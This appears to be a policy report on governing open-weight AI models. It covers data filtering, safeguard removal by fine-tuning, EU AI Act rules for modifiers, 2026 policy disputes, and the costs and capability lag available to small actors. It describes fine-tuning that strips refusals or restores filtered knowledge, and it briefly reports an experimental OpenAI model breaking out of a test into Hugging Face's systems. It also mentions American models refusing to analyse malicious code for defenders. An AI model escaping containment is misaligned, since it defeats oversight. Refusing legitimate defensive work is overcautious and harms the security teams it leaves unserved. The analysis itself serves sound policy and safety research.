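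The team tested the models with public multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions, but about as well on general knowledge. When the team fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added to other models after training.

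Ten thousand training steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the collection and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has yet established how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

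A model trained without certain material can still use it if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of such material helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same warning in its November 2026 survey, because search tools can supply what a developer left out.

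This weakness may matter less than it seems. A person who can find the right passage has already done much of the work without the model. Experts also search better than novices. If the same is true of models, one that lacks background knowledge may find and use less. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Rathi and Radford (2026) report encouraging evidence in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed individual tokens from the training data, whereas earlier researchers had usually removed whole documents. The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

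Filtering also worked better as the models grew. The largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The filtered models were also ten times more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. However, the largest model tested was far smaller than those in common use. Medicine is also a large subject with recognizable vocabulary, while text that would help an attacker may be rarer and harder to tell apart from ordinary science.

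Results outside these experiments are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but companies rarely publish how much data they removed. Filtering is also less useful against behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as abusive language, and it is unclear how a developer could remove knowledge of hacking without also removing what defenders need. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute ranks careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with letting auditors test the full model, including altered versions, before release.

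### Biological design models

Some AI models process genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Biologists use these biological design models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to propose new sequences. The models do not hold conversations, so developers cannot rely on training them to refuse requests. Instead, they have mainly left certain data out of training. Evo 2, a large DNA model released with open weights in 2025, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. In its developers' own tests, the model handled such viral sequences poorly.

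Those tests examined the model as its developers released it. Wei and colleagues later tested open-weight biological models and found that fine-tuning could restore some of the knowledge that filtering had excluded. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering narrow scientific topics is not a durable safeguard.

The success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is therefore weak evidence that it will last in biological design models. O'Brien and colleagues removed written knowledge about a whole field, and they expected good replacement data to be expensive. Scientists share many genome sequences openly, so getting data may be less of an obstacle for an attacker. However, tests of biological design models mostly measure how well they predict sequences or the effects of mutations. A high score does not mean that a person could use the model to make a working virus, which would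 also require laboratory skill and materials.

### What modification is good for

Someone who runs a model on her own computer does not have to send her data to anyone. A hospital could use one to summarize patient records that it is not allowed to share with an outside company, and Pruitt could train hers on unpublished results. Hadley worries about terrorists using altered models, but he still calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field. His CTC Sentinel article lists cost, privacy, regulatory compliance, control and national sovereignty among the reasons organizations choose them. A country that will never build its own leading model can run one under its own laws, and nobody abroad can switch it off.

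Modification also lets people improve a model for uses that its developer neglected. A company that earns most of its money from English speakers has little reason to spend much on smaller languages. People with enough text in those languages can continue training a model that already has broad abilities, which costs far less than training one from the beginning. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built models for Southeast Asian languages this way, starting from open-weight models by Google and Meta.

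There is less evidence of the wider economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub, a code-sharing site, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. GitHub also reported a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and linked it indirectly to the availability of open AI tools. The same three writers argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that open weights give start-ups, teachers and governments access to tools that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. These benefits are plausible, but neither work measures how much of the growth came from open-weight models.

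The benefit to safety research is easier to demonstrate. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models because they were free to alter them, which they could not have done with a closed model without its developer's help. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare them. Closed models benefit too, because their developers often adopt techniques worked out on open ones, according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

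Even removing refusals can have a legitimate purpose. A security tester may need a model to write an attack on her own employer's network, and a novelist may want a convincing villain. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications using models without safeguards and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and their descriptions usually do not show which. Private use makes this harder to determine, because running a model privately keeps a hospital's records confidential but also hides an attacker's requests.

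## Who answers for an open-weight model after someone modifies it?

Suppose Pruitt removes the refusals from her downloaded model and posts the altered copy online, where a stranger uses it to plan a poisoning. The stranger is to blame, but a government might also want someone to answer for the model, such as the company that built it, Pruitt, or the website hosting her copy. The European Union has detailed rules on this, and Pruitt would almost certainly have no duties under them.

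### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act makes providers responsible for meeting its rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is any individual or organization, inside or outside the EU, that develops or commissions such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model for regulators and for firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of those models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

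The Act recognizes that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but it does not specify how much fine-tuning that takes. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines that July. A downstream modifier, meaning a person or firm that alters a model someone else built, becomes the provider of the altered version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission measures this mainly by compute:

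1. The modifier finds out how much compute the original developer used for training, or estimates it.
2. She estimates how much compute her own modification used.
3. If her figure is more than a third of the original, she becomes a provider.
4. If she can neither find nor estimate the original figure, she compares hers with a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 for any other.

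A modifier who becomes a provider usually has duties only for the modification, so she would document her changes and the data she added. If she becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model, she takes on all the extra duties for such models and must notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because a larger model needs more compute to learn from the same data. With a fixed threshold, people modifying large models would cross it sooner than people making the same change to small ones. An earlier draft used a fixed threshold, which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran put at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

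### How far below the line an individual falls

If an open-weight model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, Pruitt becomes a provider only if her modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original training compute.

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate her figure. The first multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. According to the Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026), people can often complete fine-tuning on modest systems within days or even hours, so suppose that Pruitt rents eight Nvidia H800 chips for a day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives this chip a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and assumes that fine-tuning reaches 15% to 35% of it. At the top of that range, she uses:

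8 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 42,000 times below the line. She would have to keep the eight chips running for 114 years to cross it.

The second method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out when Pruitt compares her run with the original. She would need to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the model has 400 billion parameters, its developer used about 12.5 trillion tokens. She would need more than 4 trillion, while her laboratory notes might come to 10 million.

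Companies also fall well short. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research finding that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a company's model, uses the EU's method to estimate that all stages of the model's training took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 88,000 hours of chip time. The table compares these amounts with the line for the 3 × 10^25 model. The third row shows how much scientific text O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore filtered knowledge.

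| Modification | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original training | Times below the line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million tokens of laboratory notes | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.00008% | 420,000 |
| Eight chips for a day | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.0008% | 42,000 |
| 300 million tokens of scientific text | 7.2 × 10^20 | 0.0024% | 14,000 |
| 1% of the original training | 3 × 10^23 | 1% | 33 |
| A company's multi-stage training | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.5% | 22 |

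If the developer had kept its training figure secret, Pruitt's day of fine-tuning would still have been about 14,000 times below the substitute line. Under the draft's fixed line, she would have become a provider in less than two weeks. An individual could cross the final line more easily with a small model. The Commission lists a language model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Eight chips could do a third of that computation in about six months, but such a model is far too weak to be a serious concern. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

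To be a provider, Pruitt must also place the altered model on the market in the course of a commercial activity, though she need not charge for it. If she keeps the model at home for her own research, she has no duties, however much compute she uses. The guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, but whether a hobbyist's free upload is a commercial activity is debatable.

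### What compute leaves out

The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. People can undo refusals in minutes, far less time than Pruitt's day of training. A small amount of the right training can also add a lot of ability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which did substantially better on hard science and mathematics questions after a small amount of training in reasoning. Spending the same compute on more ordinary training would barely have changed the scores.

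The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass one-third. The guidelines could be read more strictly, because the one-third figure is only "indicative" and someone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly. The Commission will base its enforcement on the FAQ's interpretation, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative one.

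A regulator could instead sort modifications by type, as Hacker and Holweg proposed in 2025. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarizes their scheme, which treats minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards) as substantial. Pruitt could train the model on her notes without becoming a provider, but she would become one if she removed its refusals. This scheme fits the danger better than a compute threshold, but it would apply to many more people, and someone would have to decide when fine-tuning stops being minor.

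Whichever measure a regulator uses, it has to find out what modifiers did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing compute rules rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent way to check that they have disclosed every training run. A regulator can question a large company's staff and examine its records, but an individual who trains at home leaves much less evidence.

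Below the line, nobody is the provider of the altered version, but the original developer is still responsible for the model it released. If that model poses systemic risk, the developer must assess the risks from its use even if the weights are open. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order recalls and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not reach copies people had already downloaded. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on August 24.

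Pruitt could also acquire duties by altering a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, so a modifier could have duties after training the model very little. The main obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

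### Duties for the modifier, the developer or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which governments could combine.

A government could require anyone who modifies an open-weight model to register, test the altered model, restore damaged safeguards or report accidents. The regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification, and well-meaning modifiers would know what to do. The main objection is that there are thousands of modifiers, from individuals to multinationals. Small firms would bear the heaviest burden, and some people would ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply or did not expect anyone to check. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge whether they have made it more dangerous.

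Original developers have more money and expertise than the people who modify their models, and there are far fewer of them. A regulator could make them vet customers before allowing fine-tuning, watch for dangerous training data and cut off anyone who misuses the model. These measures suit closed models, and Williams and colleagues accept that many would be impractical for open ones. The developer of an open-weight model could still test altered versions before releasing the original, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and warn people which changes are dangerous. But no developer can foresee every change, and one that expects punishment for other people's modifications may forbid useful ones. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid it to do itself.

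**Liability and guidance.** A government could add no new duties and leave injured people to sue under tort law, which generally requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It could also publish voluntary advice. Courts can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw, and careful modifiers would face few new burdens. However, a victim would have to prove that a particular modifier was careless and that this caused the harm, usually without access to the model's history. Suing Pruitt might also be pointless if she had no money. The people who sued Halford's company knew who had injected them, yet they still waited years without a result.

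Williams and colleagues recommend guidance first, then duties on original developers that take account of modification, with duties on modifiers held in reserve. The duties they sketch for modifiers would apply only to models that the law already regulates, and only to people who knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to think they had created an unacceptable risk. Those people would have to register and show either that the altered model was still safe enough or that they had contained the danger.

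Under this proposal, Pruitt would have duties if she deliberately removed a regulated model's refusals, even if it took her only an afternoon. She would probably have none if training the model on her laboratory notes weakened its refusals by accident and she never noticed. This matches the risk better than the one-third rule does. A terrorist would not register, but prosecutors could charge him for that before he hurt anyone. They had no such charge against Larry Wayne Harris over his mail-order bacterium. The drawback is that security testers and novelists with harmless reasons to remove refusals would also have to register.

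Some modifications are dangerous enough to forbid. Williams and colleagues note that a British bill introduced in 2025 would make it a crime to have AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material. Because such an offence depends on what someone made the model for, it can apply to a person who used almost no compute.

### Two tests of control in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts.

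The government could take the models away from everyone by writing to one company. This control was crude, because Americans also lost access to models they were entitled to use. The directive also rested on the debatable idea that using a model on a company's server counts as an export. Within days, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. An American customer who had just lost Fable 5 could have downloaded it, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could have disabled that copy by writing to Z.ai.

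In August Z.ai tried to keep some control over its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws and planned to delay releasing the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so capable. During that time, Z.ai would test and strengthen the model's safety controls and let only selected security partners use it, in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that its control would end when it released the weights.

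The delay was probably more useful for fixing other people's software than for making the model safer. Users could easily remove any refusals Z.ai added in those two weeks. But if a security partner used the model to find a flaw in widely used software, and the owner fixed it, that flaw would stay fixed after the release. Z.ai claimed its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Two weeks is a short time to find and repair many flaws, and owners of older systems often take much longer to install a fix.

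Z.ai chose the delay, set its length and judged whether it had done enough. The announcement was also good advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release immediately is telling customers that the model is powerful.

### The July dispute over open weights

By July, there were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face responded with an open letter dated July 24, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories stress cost, privacy and competition. They argue that concentrating AI in a few closed models would create "single points of failure", while open release lets many researchers find and fix weaknesses. They concede that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they think prohibition is the wrong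 response and want governments to avoid premature restrictions.

Other defenders care more about political power than about business. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, writes that a dissident planning a protest cannot safely use a closed model, because the company can read her requests and a government can demand them. Many people under authoritarian rule also have no bank card that an American company will accept. An open-weight model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough for activists' work.

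Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the computer scientist Ion Stoica objects to letting a few companies control the most powerful systems. Stoica also doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight.

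Within days of the letter, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about the dangers he feared, because they were unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of another company's model. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all models, open or closed, above a certain level of capability.

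Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep rivals out. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but that this had never been his goal. The signatories of the letter have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Hugging Face depends on people sharing models. OpenAI has interests on both sides because it sells closed models and has released open ones. Its name is on the letter, although Axios describes it as joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models.

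These interests are a reason to examine each side's arguments carefully, but they do not show which side is right. Both sides reject a blanket ban, accept that nobody can recall released weights and favour targeted rules against improper distillation. They disagree about whether the developer of a very capable open model should have to pass a test before releasing it.

Such a test would be harder for open models to pass. A company whose closed model fails can add filters and monitoring and try again, but users can remove these safeguards from an open-weight model. If the testers examined altered versions, as they should, some capable models might never pass and would in effect be banned. That explains the signatories' worry about restrictions, but the test is still justified because it should catch models that are dangerous after cheap alterations. The stronger concern is who would set the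 pass mark, because a rule that Anthropic helped to write could exclude its competitors.

The two sides also disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories have a good recent example from cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 after American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Amodei thinks the attacker may have the advantage in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. Both could be right, because a vaccine cannot reach many people within days as a software fix can.

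Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global, so China would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest. Until China agrees to testing, an American test would delay American open models while people downloaded Chinese ones. Neither side proposes any duty for someone like Pruitt. The letter opposes restrictions on release, and Anthropic's tests would end before she downloaded anything.

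### American bills and state laws

The three bills before Congress in December 2026 also target developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23 and proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its requirements vary with the developer's size, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a sponsor who said it focused on "the handful of companies" at the frontier. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place. No version plausibly targets an individual who fine-tunes a model.

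The MONITOR Act could require Pruitt to get approval before posting an altered copy of an advanced model, but only if the law treated her copy as an advanced model in its own right. If the law's definition counted all the compute behind a model, including the original developer's, she might need approval, but if it counted only what she had used herself, she would be exempt.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If Pruitt's fine-tuning made a model behave recklessly, the original developer would argue that the model was no longer its own, and Pruitt would argue that most of the behaviour came from the original training. Unless the bill settled who was liable, a court would have to decide. The question matters most to companies that release open weights, since they might be liable for thousands of versions they have never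 seen.

State laws do not apply to Pruitt either. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers people who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any fine-tuning they do, and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Her day of fine-tuning used about 1/400,000 of that computation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic and OpenAI have backed different versions of a frontier AI bill, both about companies that build frontier models. Anthropic's preferred version would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the attorney general sue. The version OpenAI endorsed contains neither provision.

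### What hosting sites allow

Because modifiers have so few legal duties, the rules of the site where they post their work may matter more. The EU guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it. Hosting sites therefore decide most of what they will carry, apart from plainly illegal material. Williams and colleagues leave hosting sites for future research.

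Hugging Face prohibits unlawful content, malware and sexual material involving children. It does not prohibit models that don't refuse requests in general, which is why 10a Labs could find so many there. People who upload a model can require others to give contact details or wait for approval before downloading it. The EU guidelines do not treat a model as closed because it has reasonable user checks of this kind or licence terms that restrict dangerous uses. But the uploader chooses whether to use these controls, and someone who posts a model to spread it without safeguards has no reason to.

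A site could refuse such models altogether, and many would be easy to find because they are labeled "uncensored" to attract users. But the security tester and the novelist would lose access along with the criminal, and the site would lose some users. Hugging Face also has a commercial reason to keep its rules loose, since its value depends on how many models people share there. Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy at the company, argues for looking beyond the model to the permissions people give an AI system and the isolated environments they run it in. That is sensible advice for a firm, but Hugging Face cannot see what permissions Pruitt gives a model on her own computer.

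Users can also move banned models to another site. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face.

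## How far can a small actor get towards dangerous AI capabilities?

A small actor is an individual or small group without the money, staff or data centres of a major AI developer. Such an actor could seek a dangerous AI capability by training a model from scratch, altering an open-weight model, or using a model that a company hosts. These routes differ greatly in cost and in how easily others would notice them.

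### The price of each route

To train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, Pruitt would need about 8 million hours on the type of chip she rented for fine-tuning, running at the same speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $16 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. Training at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much, and any cloud company would notice a customer of that size.

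Altering an open-weight model is far cheaper. Pruitt's day of fine-tuning on eight chips would cost less than $400 at the same rate, and removing a model's refusals usually takes less. Running the model afterwards may be harder. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a top gaming graphics card holds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

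Pruitt could run a smaller model on her own machine. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. She could therefore run a model roughly as capable as last year's leading models in complete privacy, or a more capable one on rented machines, though their owner would have her payment details.

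A small actor can use a hosted model without owning the hardware to run it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it cost roughly $85 to have one of Anthropic's Claude models attempt a long simulated cyberattack (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The company that runs the model can read the requests and close the account, so people who expect to be shut out use stolen accounts or unofficial resellers.

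| Route | Example | Approximate cost | Who could notice |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Train a model | One run of 10^25 FLOP | $16 million | Chip sellers, cloud companies, and regulators if a compute threshold applies |
| Alter an open-weight model | Eight rented chips for a day | under $400 | The cloud company, or nobody if she owns the chips |
| Use a hosted model | One long simulated attack | $85 | The company that runs the model |

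### How far open models trail

An altered model is rarely much more capable than the original, so the danger depends heavily on how good open-weight models are. Testers measure this with the capability lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in open-weight ones.

AISI estimated the lag in cybersecurity with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and eight suited experts. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack. Most models had ten runs, each limited to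 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, and then stalled at about step 11. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

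AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. The simulation also started the models inside the network, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it is easier than breaking into a well-run company. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The result also does not measure ability in biology or other subjects.

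CAISI reached similar figures with different tests. It rated GLM-5.2 as close to Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities and close to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall abilities. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so a lag calculated from their own figures will usually be too short.

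The lag varies because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Three months later AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 but recorded no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of problems.

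By the end of the year, open-weight models had matched much of the April jump in ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, did about as well as a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, while the ability available to anyone had risen.

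Two other estimates use different measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index and GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general scores on December 3 and counted the days since a closed model had first reached them.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, narrow tasks | 4 months |
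| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, simulated network | under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber, newer networks | about 5 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

An average lag can hide large differences between tasks, as Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) shows. When models guessed where people lived from a week of anonymized posts, the typical error was 26 kilometres for the open model Kimi K3 and 20 for the best Claude model. When they guessed where a photograph was taken, the errors were 385 and 37 kilometres. In simulations where models wrote software to guide a drone to a vehicle, Claude Opus 5's software hit the target on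 20% of launches and Kimi K3's on 1.6%. Someone trying to locate an anonymous critic would lose little by using an open model, but someone trying to build a guided weapon would lose a great deal. Anthropic ran these tests itself and has a commercial interest in showing that its models are ahead, but the uneven results are hard to explain by bias alone.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs let more people reproduce a capability, but they also help the companies that spend most. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

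1. A developer invests i dollars in computing. The money buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware.
2. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on how efficient the training methods are.
3. Performance therefore depends on investment through p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware and methods both improve, so the same i gives a higher p each year.
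4. Anyone aiming for a fixed level of performance needs less money each year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect.
5. Anyone spending a fixed amount gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from it too, so they still reach new capabilities first.

Their figures suggest that the cost of reaching a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the computing needed for that result halved every nine months. This fits one of their examples, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

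At this rate, Pruitt would wait a little over six years for her $16 million training run to fall to $5,000. By then, a company that still spent $16 million could train a model that would have cost about $50 billion at the original prices. Leading companies also increase their spending and keep some of their methods secret, so their lead could grow.

The release of weights matters so much to small actors because of this six-year wait. Once a developer publishes a model, nobody else has to pay to train it, and the wait falls to the few months in the table above. Pilz and colleagues also describe release as a way for others to overcome the investment barrier.

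The leaders' advantage also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Handwriting classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one would hardly matter. Some harmful tasks may be similar. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. A disinformation campaign gains little from using the best model if a small one persuades people about as well. Hacking is different, because defenders with better models can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker models find them.

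In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before smaller groups catch up a "critical period" and say governments and companies should use it to prepare. They accept that some dangers may not follow this pattern. For example, a small laboratory could be the first to build a specialized model that predicts how a virus interacts with its host, because such a model may need little computing power.

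### What happens to an $85 run

Prices for using models are falling faster than prices for training them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the same rate applied to simulated cyberattacks, the $85 run would cost about $6.50 after one year and 50 cents after two.

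Other estimates are slower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so the same run would cost between 85 cents and $3.40 after two years. The rate evidently depends on the task. The paper cites work in which the price fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

AISI's own prices vary just as widely. Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 got about equally far through the simulated network, at $85 and an estimated $46 a run. The price fell less than twofold in seven months, or roughly threefold a year. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, the price fell 45-fold in five months, from $12.50 to 28 cents a task. These are probably the easier tasks, so cheap models may be driving down the price of routine hacking much faster than the price of a long attack. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro on the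 simulated network cost only $1.19, but it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

A successful attack can also cost more than a single run, because some runs fail. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds one time in ten costs $850 per completed attack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports the cost of working attacks, which is closer to what an attacker would pay. GLM-5.3 produced them for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could already afford that, and at Epoch AI's rate of price decline the cost would fall below $80 in a year. But this projection assumes that Firefox stays as easy to attack, and its developers can also use cheaper models to defend it.

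### Why compute thresholds miss small actors

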